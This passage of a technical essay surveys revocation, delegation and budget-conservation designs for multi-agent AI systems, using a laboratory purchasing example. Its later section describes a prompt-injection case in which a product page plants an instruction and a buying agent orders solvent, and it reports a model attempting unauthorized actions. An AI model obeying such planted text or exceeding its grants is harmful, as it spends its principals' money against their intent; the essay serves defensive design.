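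System R worked this out from a timestamp stored with each grant, without replaying history. After a revocation, the algorithm finds the earliest remaining grant that the recipient may pass on, revokes every grant that the recipient made before that time, and repeats the procedure for each agent that loses a grant. In the example, the earliest remaining grant dates from 10:30, so the algorithm revokes the grant that the recipient made at 10:20.

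A simpler rule, "keep the right if the agent has another source", would let two agents keep a revoked right by granting it to each other. The buying agent grants the right to the helper at 10:20, and the helper grants it back at 10:25. When the coordinator revokes the buying agent's right, the helper appears to be another source. Comparing the timestamps reveals the circle, because a grant made at 10:25 cannot support one made at 10:20. Tokens that contain their parent's hash cannot form such a circle, because no token can contain the hash of its own descendant.

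Griffiths and Wade made one mistake. When somebody repeated a grant, their system kept only the earlier timestamp. In 1978 Ronald Fagin showed that this could deny a user a right that the user should have. A sequence of five events is enough to produce the fault:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The coordinator grants the right to the buying agent |
| 10:10 | The buying agent grants it to the helper |
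| 10:20 | The manager grants it to the buying agent |
| 10:30 | The buying agent grants it to the helper again |
| 10:40 | The coordinator revokes its grant |

Without the 10:00 grant, the helper's first grant would have failed and its second would have succeeded, so the helper should keep the right. But the system discarded the 10:30 grant as a duplicate, so it finds only the 10:10 grant and removes it because nothing supports it any longer. Fagin corrected this by storing both grants, and he proved the modified mechanism correct. Agents repeat requests whenever an answer is slow, so this error would occur often under a specification that merges duplicates.

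Later databases kept the mechanism essentially unchanged, according to *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University. SQL, the standard database language, also offers a cautious variant called RESTRICT, which, according to slides from Harvey Mudd College, rejects a revocation if the recipient has passed the right on. This would be a bad default for agents, because a buying agent under an attacker's control could block revocation of its own token by deriving another from it for a helper.

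Whether the helper keeps its right depends on when the manager made an unrelated grant, which Griffiths and Wade called "unattractive but acceptable". They offered an alternative in which a user could attach a label to a grant. Revoking that grant would remove everything passed on under the label, even if the recipient had other sources. They modelled this on capability systems, in which every copy comes from exactly one earlier copy. A capability token with a parent hash works this way by default, so the result of revoking it is predictable, but a helper with a legitimate second source is sometimes cut off.

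### Same permissions today, different answers tomorrow

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that once rights can be revoked, a specification must store more than who currently has which right. In its example, an agent has scheduled a data export, and the organization then revokes the grant to the agent's manager. The export must fail if the agent's right came only through that manager, but it may go ahead if the organization had also granted the agent the right directly. Before the revocation, both cases have the same agents with the same rights, and even the same map of who can reach whom through chains of grants.

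Choi and colleagues therefore define two histories as leading to the same *residual authorization state* if every later sequence of grants, revocations and uses is valid after both or after neither. An exact monitor, one that never gives a wrong answer, needs at least one internal state for each residual state.

A line of agents gives a lower bound on the number of states that share one map of who can reach whom. A root grants the right to the first of *N* agents, and each agent grants it to the next. An agent may also receive a shortcut, which is a grant from someone further back in the line than its immediate neighbour. Shortcuts do not change who can reach whom, because the line already connects everyone. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, each present or absent, so at least 2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2) states share the same map. A test can distinguish any two of them. For example, revoking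 every other grant to the last agent and then having it try to use the right shows whether the root granted it the right directly.

The laboratory's three agents give three shortcuts and eight states, while ten agents give 45 shortcuts and about 35 trillion states. The memory requirement grows much more slowly than the number of states, because 45 bits can identify any one of the 35 trillion. Without revocation, an exact monitor for *N* agents needs memory of order *N* for each right, since a list of the authorized agents is enough. With unrestricted cascading or persistent-edge revocation, it needs order *N*². Under the persistent-edge rule, one right and a thousand agents require a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

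Limiting each agent to one grantor per right reduces the requirement to order *N* log *N*, but the agents lose their spare grants. A monitor that forgets part of the history will make errors that no amount of computation can repair. If it keeps half as many bits of information as there are shortcut bits, it will be wrong about a randomly chosen shortcut at least 11 per cent of the time.

The theorems assume that anyone who may use a right may also grant it, and that rights do not interact. Tokens with depth limits and constraints on amounts do not fit that model exactly. But these tokens have more distinctions than the model does, so a table listing only current permissions would be no safer for them.

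### Models as keepers of the record

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models give the right answers. They built pairs of cases with the same present permissions, later revocation and question, but opposite correct answers. A model solved a pair only if it got both cases right. Four open-weight models that saw an extract of the events, at most 256 tokens long, solved 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 pairs. When the models also received a trusted "allow" or "deny" for the current question, they each solved 15 or 16. All four solved none when a fake lookup returned an uninformative answer.

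These figures are weak evidence of how well the models reason. The trusted decision is itself the answer, so the high scores show only that the models used it. The low scores come from extracts that lack the decisive facts. In a separate test with GPT-5.6, the two extracts in each of 32 pairs were identical, so a model that gives identical inputs the same answer could not solve any of them. With the full history, GPT-5.6 solved 30 of the 32 pairs.

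In a harder test, two models, Qwen and Gemma, kept their own notes of up to 1,024 tokens as events arrived. Given an exact record of the grants, Qwen solved 94 of 96 pairs and Gemma solved 88. With their own notes, they solved 57 and 61, although the exact record would always have fitted within the limit. Some notes lost the parent of a surviving grant, and some were adequate but the model still answered wrongly. An agent should therefore not be the only keeper of its own authorization history. In a final comparison, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each of two sets of 128 cases. All eight took effect when the model's judgement was final, and none did when an enforcement point checked the record.

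### What the specification must record

A service that stores grants centrally should keep every grant, even those that look redundant, along with its issuer, recipient, parent and time.

With token chains, the buying agent presents T0 and T1 with each order, so the ordering service reads the history from the chain and only has to store the revocation record. It can delete an entry once the token's chain has expired, which is 18:00 for T0 and everything under it. Revoking T0 also stops descendants that the manager was never told about.

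To cut off the buying agent completely, the manager must revoke both T1 and T4, but T1 contains no reference to T4. If the coordinator derived several tokens for the agent offline, only the coordinator and the agent may know how many exist. A specification could require holders to report each derivation, but a deceived coordinator might not do so. The safe course is then to revoke T0 and T4 and issue new tokens to the agents that should still have them.

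### A relay that the grantor can switch off

The oldest way to revoke a capability leaves the resource itself unchanged. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, examined the conflict between letting holders pass capabilities on freely and letting owners take them back later. The thesis gives two examples of why an owner might want them back, an employee leaving the company and a renter paying late. Its solution uses indirection, and programmers now usually call the result a *revocable forwarder*.

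In the laboratory, the coordinator would keep T1's rights and run a small relay. It would give the buying agent a capability for the relay, which forwards each permitted order to the ordering service. To revoke the agent's access, the coordinator switches the relay off. Each recipient can have its own relay, so the coordinator can cut off one recipient without affecting the others. If the buying agent runs a second relay for its helper, the helper's orders pass through both relays and stop when either is switched off. Redell also proposed revocable parameters, which let a program lend a capability to another program it does not fully trust and withdraw it later.

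A relay can revoke a right quickly and needs no change to the ordering service. But it must be running and reachable for every order, it adds a delay, and it reads everything that passes through. The ordering service also receives requests signed by the relay, so nobody can prove from the service's log alone which agent made a request. These drawbacks are minor for three agents on one platform. Between organisations, each relay is another machine that somebody must trust and maintain.

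### Expiry, lists, checks and leases

Without a relay, the enforcement point has to check for itself whether a token is still valid. Expiry is the simplest method, because the token contains its expiry time. A *lease* is a short-lived token that the issuer renews as long as it approves, so the issuer can revoke the right by refusing the next renewal. With a *revocation list*, the issuer publishes the cancelled tokens and the service fetches a new copy at intervals. With an *online check*, the service queries the issuer about every request.

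A specification can easily leave questions about revocation lists open. An IETF draft on revocation in OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting and signing messages, raises the questions of where a user should look for revocations and how often. It also notes that anyone who can alter a certificate can remove the revocation from it, making it look valid. The buying agent could likewise remove a revocation notice attached to its own token. The ordering service must therefore get the list from a source that the agent does not control, or require a signed list whose validity period includes the current time, as SPKI does.

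The delay matters more for agents than for people because agents act faster. In the worst case, the number of calls that a holder can make after a revocation is

exposure = call rate × remaining lifetime

Suppose the price-checking agent makes 20 searches a second and the manager revokes T2 at noon. If the ordering service relies on expiry alone, the agent can keep searching until 18:00 and make another 432,000 searches. A 60-second lease reduces that to 1,200. A person making one request a second could make only 60 in the same minute. A fast buying agent, by contrast, would use up the 500-dollar budget long before it reached the time limit.

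### Limiting the number of calls instead of the time

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares a token to a value in a processor's cache, because both are copies of something stored elsewhere and can be out of date. Processor designers have ways to limit how stale a copy can become, and Parakhin applies four of them to revocation. The table gives the bound for each with example settings: a network delay of half a second, a check every 10 seconds, a lifetime of 60 seconds and a renewal after every 50 calls.

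| Method | Most calls after revocation | At 20 calls a second | At 2,000 calls a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the revocation to everybody at once | rate × delay | 10 | 1,000 |
| Check the record at intervals | rate × (delay + interval) | 210 | 21,000 |
| Let the token expire | rate × lifetime | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Renew after *n* calls | *n* | 50 | 50 |

Only the last row does not depend on the agent's speed. Suppose the agent has made *k* calls since its last renewal when the issuer revokes the right. It has *n* − *k* calls left, after which it must ask for a renewal, which the issuer refuses. A faster agent reaches the refusal sooner but makes no more calls before it.

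Parakhin tested the four methods in a simulation with three scenarios, running each combination ten times. In one scenario, a sales agent makes 100 calls per tick of simulated time and loses its right at tick 0. The simulation let through 500 unauthorized calls with pushed revocation, 2,400 with interval checks, 6,000 with a 60-tick lifetime and 50 with a 50-call limit. The paper's main result, a 120-fold improvement, compares the 50-call limit with the 60-tick lifetime.

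The settings determine that ratio, and a limit of 600 calls would have made it 10. Nothing in the scenario is random, so the ten runs are identical and confirm that the program follows the formulas. The formula for interval checks also fits less well than the paper reports. Its prediction matches the result only with a network delay of 1 tick, but the scenario sets the delay at 5, for which the formula predicts 2,800.

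Results in the other scenarios are more mixed. In a bank with ten slower agents and a three-level delegation chain, pushing the revocation let through 14.9 unauthorized calls on average, expiry 29.9, the call limit 32.3 and interval checks 35.3. At that speed the call limit offered no advantage over expiry. In the third scenario, the system revokes an agent's right automatically when its behaviour changes. Interval checks did best, allowing 10.8 unauthorized calls, compared with 16 for the call limit, 108 for pushing and 2,951 for expiry. The expiry figure is so high because the token's lifetime was ten times as long as the simulation, so no token could expire during it.

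Tallam cites the work as evidence that time-based revocation is "architecturally wrong" for autonomous agents. The theorem supports the narrower conclusion that a token's lifetime is a poor limit when nobody knows how fast the agent will run. An agent that places one order an hour is safe with a ten-minute token.

The call limit also holds only if the enforcement point counts the calls, because an attacker who controls the agent can ignore a counter kept by the agent's own software. If several enforcement points accept the token, they must share the counter. The limit applies to each token separately, so a coordinator that gives twenty helpers 50 calls each has exposed the laboratory to 1,000 calls. Parakhin also points out that an attacker can choose which calls to make. A single call that deletes a database does harm that fifty catalogue searches would not.

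Renewal adds little time at moderate limits. If a renewal takes as long as one call, a limit of 50 calls adds 2 per cent to the time spent on calls, and a limit of 10 adds 10 per cent. Searches could have a high limit, and orders could have a limit of one or two.

### The price of checking offline

Niyikiza's *Attenuating Authorization Tokens* leaves the revocation of individual tokens out of scope. Niyikiza presents this as inherent in a design whose enforcement points can verify a token chain without contacting a server, and recommends short token lifetimes instead.

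Suppose the ordering service has received no message since noon. It has the same information whether or not the manager revoked T0 at 12:01, so it must answer an order at 12:02 the same way in both cases. No token format can change that. The service can refuse the order even though T0 may still be valid, accept it even though T0 may have been revoked, or go online to check.

Short lifetimes shift work to whoever renews the tokens. The coordinator could replace the buying agent's token every five minutes without involving the manager, because it can derive from T0 offline. If somebody steals the buying agent's key at 11:00, the thief can use it for at most five minutes, compared with four hours under the original T1. This works only while the coordinator is honest. A deceived coordinator can keep deriving tokens until T0 expires at 18:00. To prevent that, the manager would need an online service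 to sign a new T0 every five minutes, or 108 times between 09:00 and 18:00. Clock errors also limit how short a lifetime can usefully be, because an error of 30 seconds is half the life of a 60-second token.

The draft mentions a possible companion document on cascading revocation, in which revoking a token would also invalidate its descendants, but not independent tokens held by the same agent. This is weak, global revocation under the 2001 classification. The enforcement point would apply it, so the root issuer would not need to track derived tokens, but the draft leaves open how revocation notices would reach the enforcement point.

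A specification can combine the two approaches by stating how old the service's copy of the revocation record may be. Let *δ* be the maximum age and *updated* the time stated in the latest signed copy. The service permits a request under *t* at time *τ* only if

*updated* ≥ *τ* − *δ*  and no token in chain(*t*) is in that copy

If the manager revokes T0 at time *τ*ᵣ and every copy dated later includes the revocation, the service accepts nothing under T0 after *τ*ᵣ + *δ*, apart from clock errors. The manager can prove this without knowing anything about the agents. But an attacker who cuts the connection to the record can stop all work after *δ*. Setting *δ* separately for each tool reduces the damage. With 10 seconds for orders and five minutes for searches, a short network failure blocks purchases but not price comparisons.

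Pushing revocations has a similar weakness. Parakhin notes that if the issuer waits for every receiver to confirm, one offline receiver can hold up the process. The specification has to define whether the issuer then keeps waiting or reports success while a stale copy is still in use.

### Actions already under way

System R checked a user's rights once per transaction and stored the result, so revoking a right it had already checked had no effect until the transaction ended. This was reasonable for short database transactions, but an agent's job can last for hours, and the same rule would let a revoked agent keep acting until the job ended. Checking rights at commit time avoids this, even for an order already in the queue when the manager revokes T0.

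Revoking a right immediately can leave a job half done. Suppose the buying agent orders a pump at 11:58 and plans to order its controller at 12:01. If the manager revokes T1 at noon, the laboratory is left with a pump it cannot use. A designer could let the agent finish a group of orders that the manager approved together, but an attacker who controlled the agent could use the same exception. It seems better for the laboratory to refuse the second order and tell the manager about the first.

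Revocation does not undo the pump order either. A specification should say that "as if it had never occurred" applies to the grants that remain, not to the log. The order at 11:58 was authorized when the service accepted it, and the supplier expects payment. Undoing it takes a new action, such as a call to a "cancel order" tool, and someone must hold the right to make that call. If that right was in T0, revoking T0 removes it, so the manager could keep it in a separate token that permits only cancellations. Whether the cancelled amount returns to the budget depends on the rules for spending.

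Information is the hardest thing to take back. Parakhin observes that an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after its token stops working. Tallam asks what should happen to results already derived from data when somebody revokes access to it halfway through a job. If the price-checking agent has compared prices from a supplier's confidential list, the buying agent may already have its report. The manager can have the report withdrawn only if the system recorded which token the agent used to read the list, so the log must link results to the invocations that produced them, including invocations that changed nothing.

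## Rights that are used up: budgets and single-use tokens

Suppose the coordinator adds a second buying agent and gives each agent a token with a 500-dollar limit on total spending. Both tokens are narrower than T0, so both pass the attenuation check. Together, however, the agents can spend 1,000 dollars, because the check compares each child token only with its parent.

The invoke move prevents this in the laboratory because the ordering service charges every order to T0 in one log. If suppliers A, B and C each ran an enforcement point with its own log, the two agents could overspend by dividing their orders among them. Putting a budget in the token does not help. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that the budget in an AIP token is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance, so other software still has to add up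 the spending.

### Moving a right instead of copying it

A *consumable right* is one that shrinks with use, such as the right to spend 500 dollars or to open a door once. The right to search the catalogue is not consumable, and the coordinator can share it with ten agents and still have all of it. A holder may move a consumable right, whole or in parts, but may never copy it. If a holder with balance *b* gives *b*₁ to one agent and *b*₂ to another and keeps *b*′, then

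*b*′ + *b*₁ + *b*₂ = *b*

Attenuation requires only that *b*₁ ≤ *b* and *b*₂ ≤ *b*. Under the stricter rule, a coordinator that gives 200 dollars to each buying agent has 100 left for itself.

A signed token cannot enforce this rule on its own, because anyone can copy data. Something outside the token has to track who has the money now.

### Premises that a proof uses up

Within a single proof, linear logic stops two orders from relying on the same balance. Bowers, Bauer and colleagues (2007), in *Consumable Credentials in Linear-Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, built an authorization system on this logic. Their proofs keep two lists of premises:

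Γ; Δ ⊢ *F*

This means that *F* can be proved by using each premise in Δ exactly once and those in Γ any number of times. For the laboratory, "the manager accepts supplier A" belongs in Γ, and "the buying agent may place one order" belongs in Δ. One rule copies premises from Γ into Δ, but no rule duplicates a premise that is only in Δ. Another rule proves *F* from the premise *F* only if nothing else remains in Δ, so no consumable premise is left over. Garg, Bauer and colleagues proved cut elimination, a standard soundness property, for a logic of this kind in *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge*.

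The buying agent can still put the same signed credential into two proofs and send them to two services. Each proof is correct when checked alone. Bowers and colleagues therefore require every consumable credential to name a *ratifier*, an online server that counts its uses. Their safety condition, Bounded Use, is that all the proofs in the system together use a credential at most *n* times if it allows *n* uses.

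Bowers and colleagues chose to count a use after an agent's search for a proof succeeds and before the service checks that proof. If the use counted during the search, failed attempts would waste credentials. Counting it when the service checks the proof would make the proof's validity depend on what happened earlier, so nobody could tell from the proof alone whether it is valid.

Money can still be wasted at that point. Suppose an order needs a budget credential and a single-use approval from the safety office. If one ratifier marks the money as spent and the other then refuses the approval, the laboratory loses part of its budget without getting the gloves. The design borrows techniques from fair contract signing, which aims to ensure that neither party is bound unless the other is too.

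### Budgets that a program cannot copy

Some programming languages have a similar rule. In Rust, passing a value to another part of the program can move it, and the compiler rejects any later use by the previous owner. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, used this to build a budget type with three main operations. Spending turns a budget into a smaller one and a receipt, splitting divides a budget into two that add up to the original, and merging combines two into one. A program that splits a budget and then tries to spend the original does not compile.

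Rust's ownership is *affine*, which means a program may use a value at most once, whereas linear logic requires exactly one use. A program can therefore discard a budget without spending it, which wastes money but cannot cause overspending.

Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets in 21 open-source projects. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Khan searched for complaints about cost, so the cases show that the problem recurs but not how common it is. In a wider catalogue of 110 entries, eleven involve a parent agent whose child agents collectively overspend.

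To reproduce that fault, Khan ran three child agents at once under a shared cap. Each call to the language model cost 23 thousandths of a cent.

| How the children shared the budget | Cap | Calls made per trial | Total spent | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
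| Budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three children checked the balance before any recorded its spending. The thirty trials were almost identical, so they amount to one clear demonstration rather than thirty independent results. The locked counter enforced the cap as well as the split budget did. The advantage of Rust's types is that a programmer who forgets the discipline gets a compiler error before the program can overspend.

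The third row shows a drawback of splitting. Each child received 20, but the program reserved an estimated 31 before each call, so it refused all three calls. The locked counter, with the same cap, allowed one.

Reservations can also tie up a lot of money. The default estimate averaged 6.2 times the actual cost. A nearly exact estimate added roughly one to two seconds per call. The compiler's protection works only within a single running program, so it cannot cover agents on different machines.

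### Why single-use tokens can pay twice

A service can make a token single-use by remembering its identifier and refusing it the second time. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe how this fails. A user confirms one transfer of 500 dollars, the issuer creates a single-use token, and the transfer succeeds, but the reply is lost. The agent asks again, receives a new token and transfers another 500 dollars. The user's single confirmation has led to two transfers, even though each token was used only once. In 10,152 test runs where the outcome of a call was unclear, agents frequently repeated the same call.

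Their remedy, CapLease, attaches the budget to the user's confirmation instead of to the token. The issuer keeps one durable record for each combination of action and confirmation, and a repeated request returns that record instead of creating a new one. Each permitted use then goes through three stages:

1. Issued: the use is available.
2. Prepared: an agent has claimed it, and the system has assigned it a fixed key to send with the payment.
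3. Committed: the payment service has returned a receipt with the same key.

If the reply to a payment request goes missing, the agent retries with the same idempotency key. A payment service that supports these keys returns the first result instead of paying again, but other services may pay twice, regardless of what the issuer records. The issuer must also recognise when two differently written requests mean the same payment. When an agent delegates, the child's allowance comes out of the parent's.

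Xu and colleagues built a second version that keeps the record on a server and gives the agent only a reference to it. This version protected against repeated payments as well as the first. The protection comes from the stored record, so a designer cannot get it by choosing a cleverer token format.

### Three payments from a budget of two

Lost replies do more damage when agents can return unused money. In Zhu and Wang's main example, someone authorises two paid actions. In the laboratory, this would correspond to the coordinator giving one unit to the buying agent and one to a helper.

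| Step | What happens | Payments made |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The helper spends its unit | 1 |
| 2 | The buying agent sends a payment request, and no reply arrives | 1 |
| 3 | The coordinator stops waiting and takes the buying agent's unit back | 1 |
| 4 | The coordinator gives that unit to the helper, which spends it | 2 |
| 5 | The buying agent's original payment completes | 3 |

The mistake is in step 3. The request may never have arrived, or the payment may have gone through and the reply is late. The coordinator has the same information in both cases, and no amount of waiting can rule out that the payment went through.

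Zhu and Wang prevent the error by tracking every unit until its fate is certain. At every moment, the following equation must hold:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

| Place | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Available | Credit that its holder can spend or pass on |
| In transit | Credit that has left one holder's records and not yet reached another's |
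| Reserved | Credit set aside for a request that has certainly not gone out |
| Quarantined | Credit for a request that may have gone out |
| Committed | Credit that paid for a confirmed action |
| Forfeited | Credit that somebody has given up on because the outcome stayed unknown |

The system must move a unit to quarantine before it sends the request. If it crashes between the two steps, a unit stays locked for a request that never went out. If it sent the request first, a crash could leave a payment with no credit set aside for it.

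Here are the same events under these rules. Nothing is in transit or forfeited, so each row adds up to two.

| Event | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents have their units | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The helper pays and gets a receipt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The buying agent prepares a payment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It sends the request | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No reply arrives, and the coordinator stops waiting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
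| The helper asks for another unit and is refused | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The receipt for the buying agent's payment arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Credit can leave quarantine in three ways. A signed receipt commits the amount that the service charged and releases the rest. A signed statement that the service never accepted the request, and will refuse it from now on, releases all the credit. Refusing the request from now on is not enough by itself, because a request that the service accepted earlier may still complete. Otherwise, an administrator can forfeit the credit, and it stays forfeited even if evidence turns up later.

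These rules answer several of the laboratory's questions. If supplier A is out of stock, the 200 dollars return to the budget only when signed evidence shows that the order cannot go through later. An order for 190 dollars that may incur a 15-dollar delivery charge must reserve 205 dollars. If the manager cancels the pump and the supplier refunds it, the refund does not restore the budget, because committed credit never becomes available again. The manager would have to issue a new grant.

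The balance equation covers only the records, which could add up perfectly while a payment goes unrecorded. Zhu and Wang therefore prove a second claim, that every payment matches exactly one entry in the records and that

charges on confirmed payments + maximum charges on uncertain ones ≤ issued

Forfeited credit counts as uncertain here, since the payment may have happened.

### When several agents' work comes together

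Agents often combine their results, which can lead them to count the same budget twice. Suppose the coordinator sets aside 200 dollars for a pump. Two agents research the purchase, and each reports to a third that 200 dollars is available. If the third agent adds the figures, it calculates a budget of 400 dollars.

Zhu and Wang avoid this by treating a budget as a set of individual units instead of a number. The laboratory's 500 dollars become 50,000 numbered cents, which a program can store compactly as ranges. Two credits with the sets *X*₁ and *X*₂ can merge only if

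*X*₁ ∩ *X*₂ = ∅

and the merger must cancel both originals in the same step. Here both reports refer to the same 20,000 cents, so the merger fails. A link in the task graph, which shows whose work depends on whose, carries results but no money. An agent that needs both results and money must receive the money in a separate transfer.

### Agents that lose contact with one another

Suppose one unit remains that nobody has allocated, and two agents lose contact with each other and with the coordinator. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can let either agent spend the unit on its own authority and also guarantee that only one of them does:

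1. If only the first agent receives a request, it must approve, because the protocol promises that it can keep working.
2. If only the second agent receives a request, it must approve for the same reason.
3. If both receive requests, each has exactly the information that it had when it was alone, so both approve and two payments use one unit.

If two agents share credit and lose contact, both can keep working only if the credit was divided beforehand. Each can then spend its own share, and together they cannot exceed the total. But an agent that has used up its share must stop, even if the other has money it will never need. Tossing coins to decide whether to pay does not help, since both agents may end up paying.

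### What the authors checked and what they assumed

Zhu and Wang proved their theorems by hand and then used software to look for errors. They wrote two models in TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a program can explore their possible states.

| Check | Scope | Violations of the safe rules |
|---|---|---|
| TLA+ model of payments and recovery | 2 units, 2 agents, 16,592 states | None |
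| TLA+ model of splitting and merging | 4 units, 21 states | None |
| Separate explorer in JavaScript | The payment model again, 16,592 states | None |
| Crash tests with two database processes | 10 scenarios, 9 forced crashes | None |

They also broke the rules on purpose. In one case, a timeout released quarantined credit, and the payment model, the explorer and the crash tests all detected the error. In another, a merger accepted outdated certificates without checking for overlap, and the other model showed four units being counted as eight.

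The checks are less independent than the table suggests. The explorer follows the same design as the TLA+ payment model, so it would repeat any mistake in that design. Both also give each unit exactly one location by definition, so neither could have found a duplicated unit. The hand proof and the small model of splitting and merging have to cover that case. The crash tests did not include mergers or transfers between databases, and the authors have not released the software with the paper. Together, the checks give good reason to believe that timeout refunds are unsafe and that the new rules repair them, but much less reason to trust a particular implementation on a real network.

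The guarantee about real payments also depends on strong assumptions. Storage must never lose a completed change, and the payment service must keep a record of every request and report outcomes correctly. The service must also enforce the maximum charge, so a supplier that adds a 40-dollar handling fee afterwards breaks the guarantee. An agent with the password to a supplier's website could spend outside the system. The equation applies to each root grant separately, so a manager who signs two 500-dollar root tokens by mistake has authorised 1,000 dollars, and both sets of records will still balance.

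### An online counter or divided credit

The drawback of this safeguard is that money stays locked while an order's outcome is unknown. If the laboratory has 350 dollars left and a 200-dollar order gets no reply, the agents can spend only 150 until somebody finds out what happened. If the supplier's system provides no way to find out, the 200 dollars may stay locked for good. An attacker who controls one agent could lock up money by starting orders and hiding their outcomes, so the specification should limit how much each agent can reserve. The laboratory should also prefer suppliers that let it look up an order by its key, especially for expensive goods.

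An online counter has this drawback too, because it must also keep uncertain orders charged. It differs from divided credit mainly in who can spend the remaining money and what happens when a connection fails.

| | Online counter | Divided credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can spend the remaining money | Any authorised agent that can reach the counter | Only the holder of each share |
| If the connection fails | Spending stops | Each holder continues until its share runs out |
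| Money left idle | Only what is locked for uncertain orders | Unused shares as well |
| Communication | For every order | Only to move credit between holders |

The counter suits the laboratory's current setup because every order already goes through one ordering service. Checking a shared balance there adds little delay, and if the service is down, no order could be placed even without the counter.

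Divided credit makes more sense if suppliers A, B and C check tokens themselves or if agents must keep working during network failures, but the shares are hard to choose. If the coordinator allocates 200 dollars to A, 200 to B and 100 to C, a 150-dollar order placed with C fails even when nobody has spent anything. The coordinator can move credit to C from another supplier, but only while it can reach the records for both.

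A specification can also combine the two, with small shares for routine purchases and a central balance for the rest. With 50 dollars at each supplier and 350 in the central balance, a 30-dollar order for gloves can go through during a network failure, while a 300-dollar order has to wait.

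## Stopping actions that are permitted but not intended

Suppose the manager wants gloves. At 12:10 the buying agent opens supplier A's product page to compare sizes, and the page contains a planted instruction telling purchasing agents to buy solvent. The agent orders 180 dollars' worth of solvent from supplier A. The laboratory gets the wrong goods even though the order passes every check described so far: T1 is live, the supplier and the amount are within its limits, the agent signed the request with its own key, and 350 dollars remain in the budget.

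Surapani and colleagues distinguish the *delegation graph*, which records who gave authority to whom, from the *provenance graph*, which records where content came from and where it can go. The catalogue belongs to both, because it is a tool the agents have a right to use and a source of unvetted text. A token chain describes only the delegation graph, which helps explain why checking the chain does not catch the solvent order. To stop that order, a specification needs a tighter statement of the task or some record of provenance.

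### Fitting the grant to the task

The coordinator could have stopped this order by limiting the product in T1 to `exact` "gloves". This needs no new mechanism, but it works only for values the coordinator already knows. The manager may want "two boxes of gloves from supplier A, if a box costs at most 100 dollars", and the right amount depends on a price that nobody has looked up yet. A range from 0 to 200 dollars permits that order, but it also permits many others.

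PAuth, which Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond OAuth*, can check computed values like this one. The manager signs the text of the task. Each service involved has its own language model translate the text into a short program, in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then extracts the part that determines the calls to that service, which Sharma and colleagues call an *NL slice* (NL stands for natural language). The ordering service's slice would be roughly:

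```
let price = get_price("A", "gloves")
assert price <= 100
place_order("A", 2 * price, "gloves")
```

The agent could invent a price, so each service returns its results in a signed *envelope* that ties a value to the computation that produced it. If the catalogue returns a price of 75 dollars, the agent attaches that envelope to an order for 150 dollars. The ordering service verifies the catalogue's signature, checks that 75 is at most 100, calculates 2 × 75 and compares the result with the order. Neither an order for solvent nor an order for 151 dollars of gloves matches the slice.

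A grant of this kind no longer permits a fixed set of invocations, because the set depends on signed results that arrive later. If C(*T*, *s*) is what the token *T* permits in state *s*, the comparison between tokens becomes

*T′* ⊑ *T* ⇔ for every state *s*: C(*T′*, *s*) ⊆ C(*T*, *s*)

Only the translation uses a model, and it happens once, when the manager submits the task. The model has no access to outside text, so the planted line cannot reach it. Every later decision applies the compiled rules exactly. Two services might still translate the same text differently, so a specification should store the compiled rules in the state and list the accuracy of the translation among its assumptions.

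Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, mostly from AgentDojo, a widely used prompt injection benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office and chat work. They also wrote 634 wrong calls by changing arguments, substituting tools and skipping conditions, and the check caught all of them. As originally worded, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. After they rewrote the vague tasks, all 100 did.

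"Caught" here means that the service asked the user, because PAuth never refuses a call by itself. A manager who approves requests out of habit would still buy the solvent. The same weakness affects tasks that refer to something else, such as "order what the price-checking agent recommends". The translation inserts a placeholder that no value can match, so the service asks the manager. The agent can avoid this interruption by looking up the recommendation first and submitting a rewritten task with the new value highlighted. If planted text has corrupted the recommendation, the laboratory's only protection is the manager checking the highlighted value.

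Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors will mostly cause unnecessary questions, because a wrong rule would only match an attacker's call by chance. This argument is less convincing when the errors have a common cause. If the agent and the ordering service both misread "two boxes" as two cases of ten, the rule will match the wrong order.

Translating a task cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents on average, depending on the model, and each service has to pay for its own translation. Each service also receives the full text of the task. PAuth relies on the services to stop an agent from replaying an authorized call in another session, so the laboratory would still need request identifiers and a budget.

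### Fixing one transaction in advance

*Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, ties a token to one action more simply. A transaction token, which should last only seconds, contains a SHA-256 fingerprint of the tool, its arguments and the target service. Without consulting a model, the enforcement point recomputes the fingerprint from the actual request and refuses the request if the two fingerprints differ.

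This stops the solvent order if the coordinator declares the glove order before anyone opens the page, because the buying agent's token then cannot be used to order solvent. If the buying agent instead reads the page before requesting a token, it declares the solvent order and receives a token that matches it. The draft states that it does not evaluate whether the declared action is wise. A specification that uses this method should therefore state who declares the action and require them to do so before reading any untrusted text.

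Coetzee warns that the issuer and the enforcement point must write a request in exactly the same form before computing the fingerprint, and treats any mismatch as a complete bypass of authorization. Combining the draft with another format makes this harder, because SPT-Txn requires monetary amounts to be text, while the `range` constraint in Niyikiza's draft accepts only numbers. A service that followed both drafts without a conversion rule would refuse every order.

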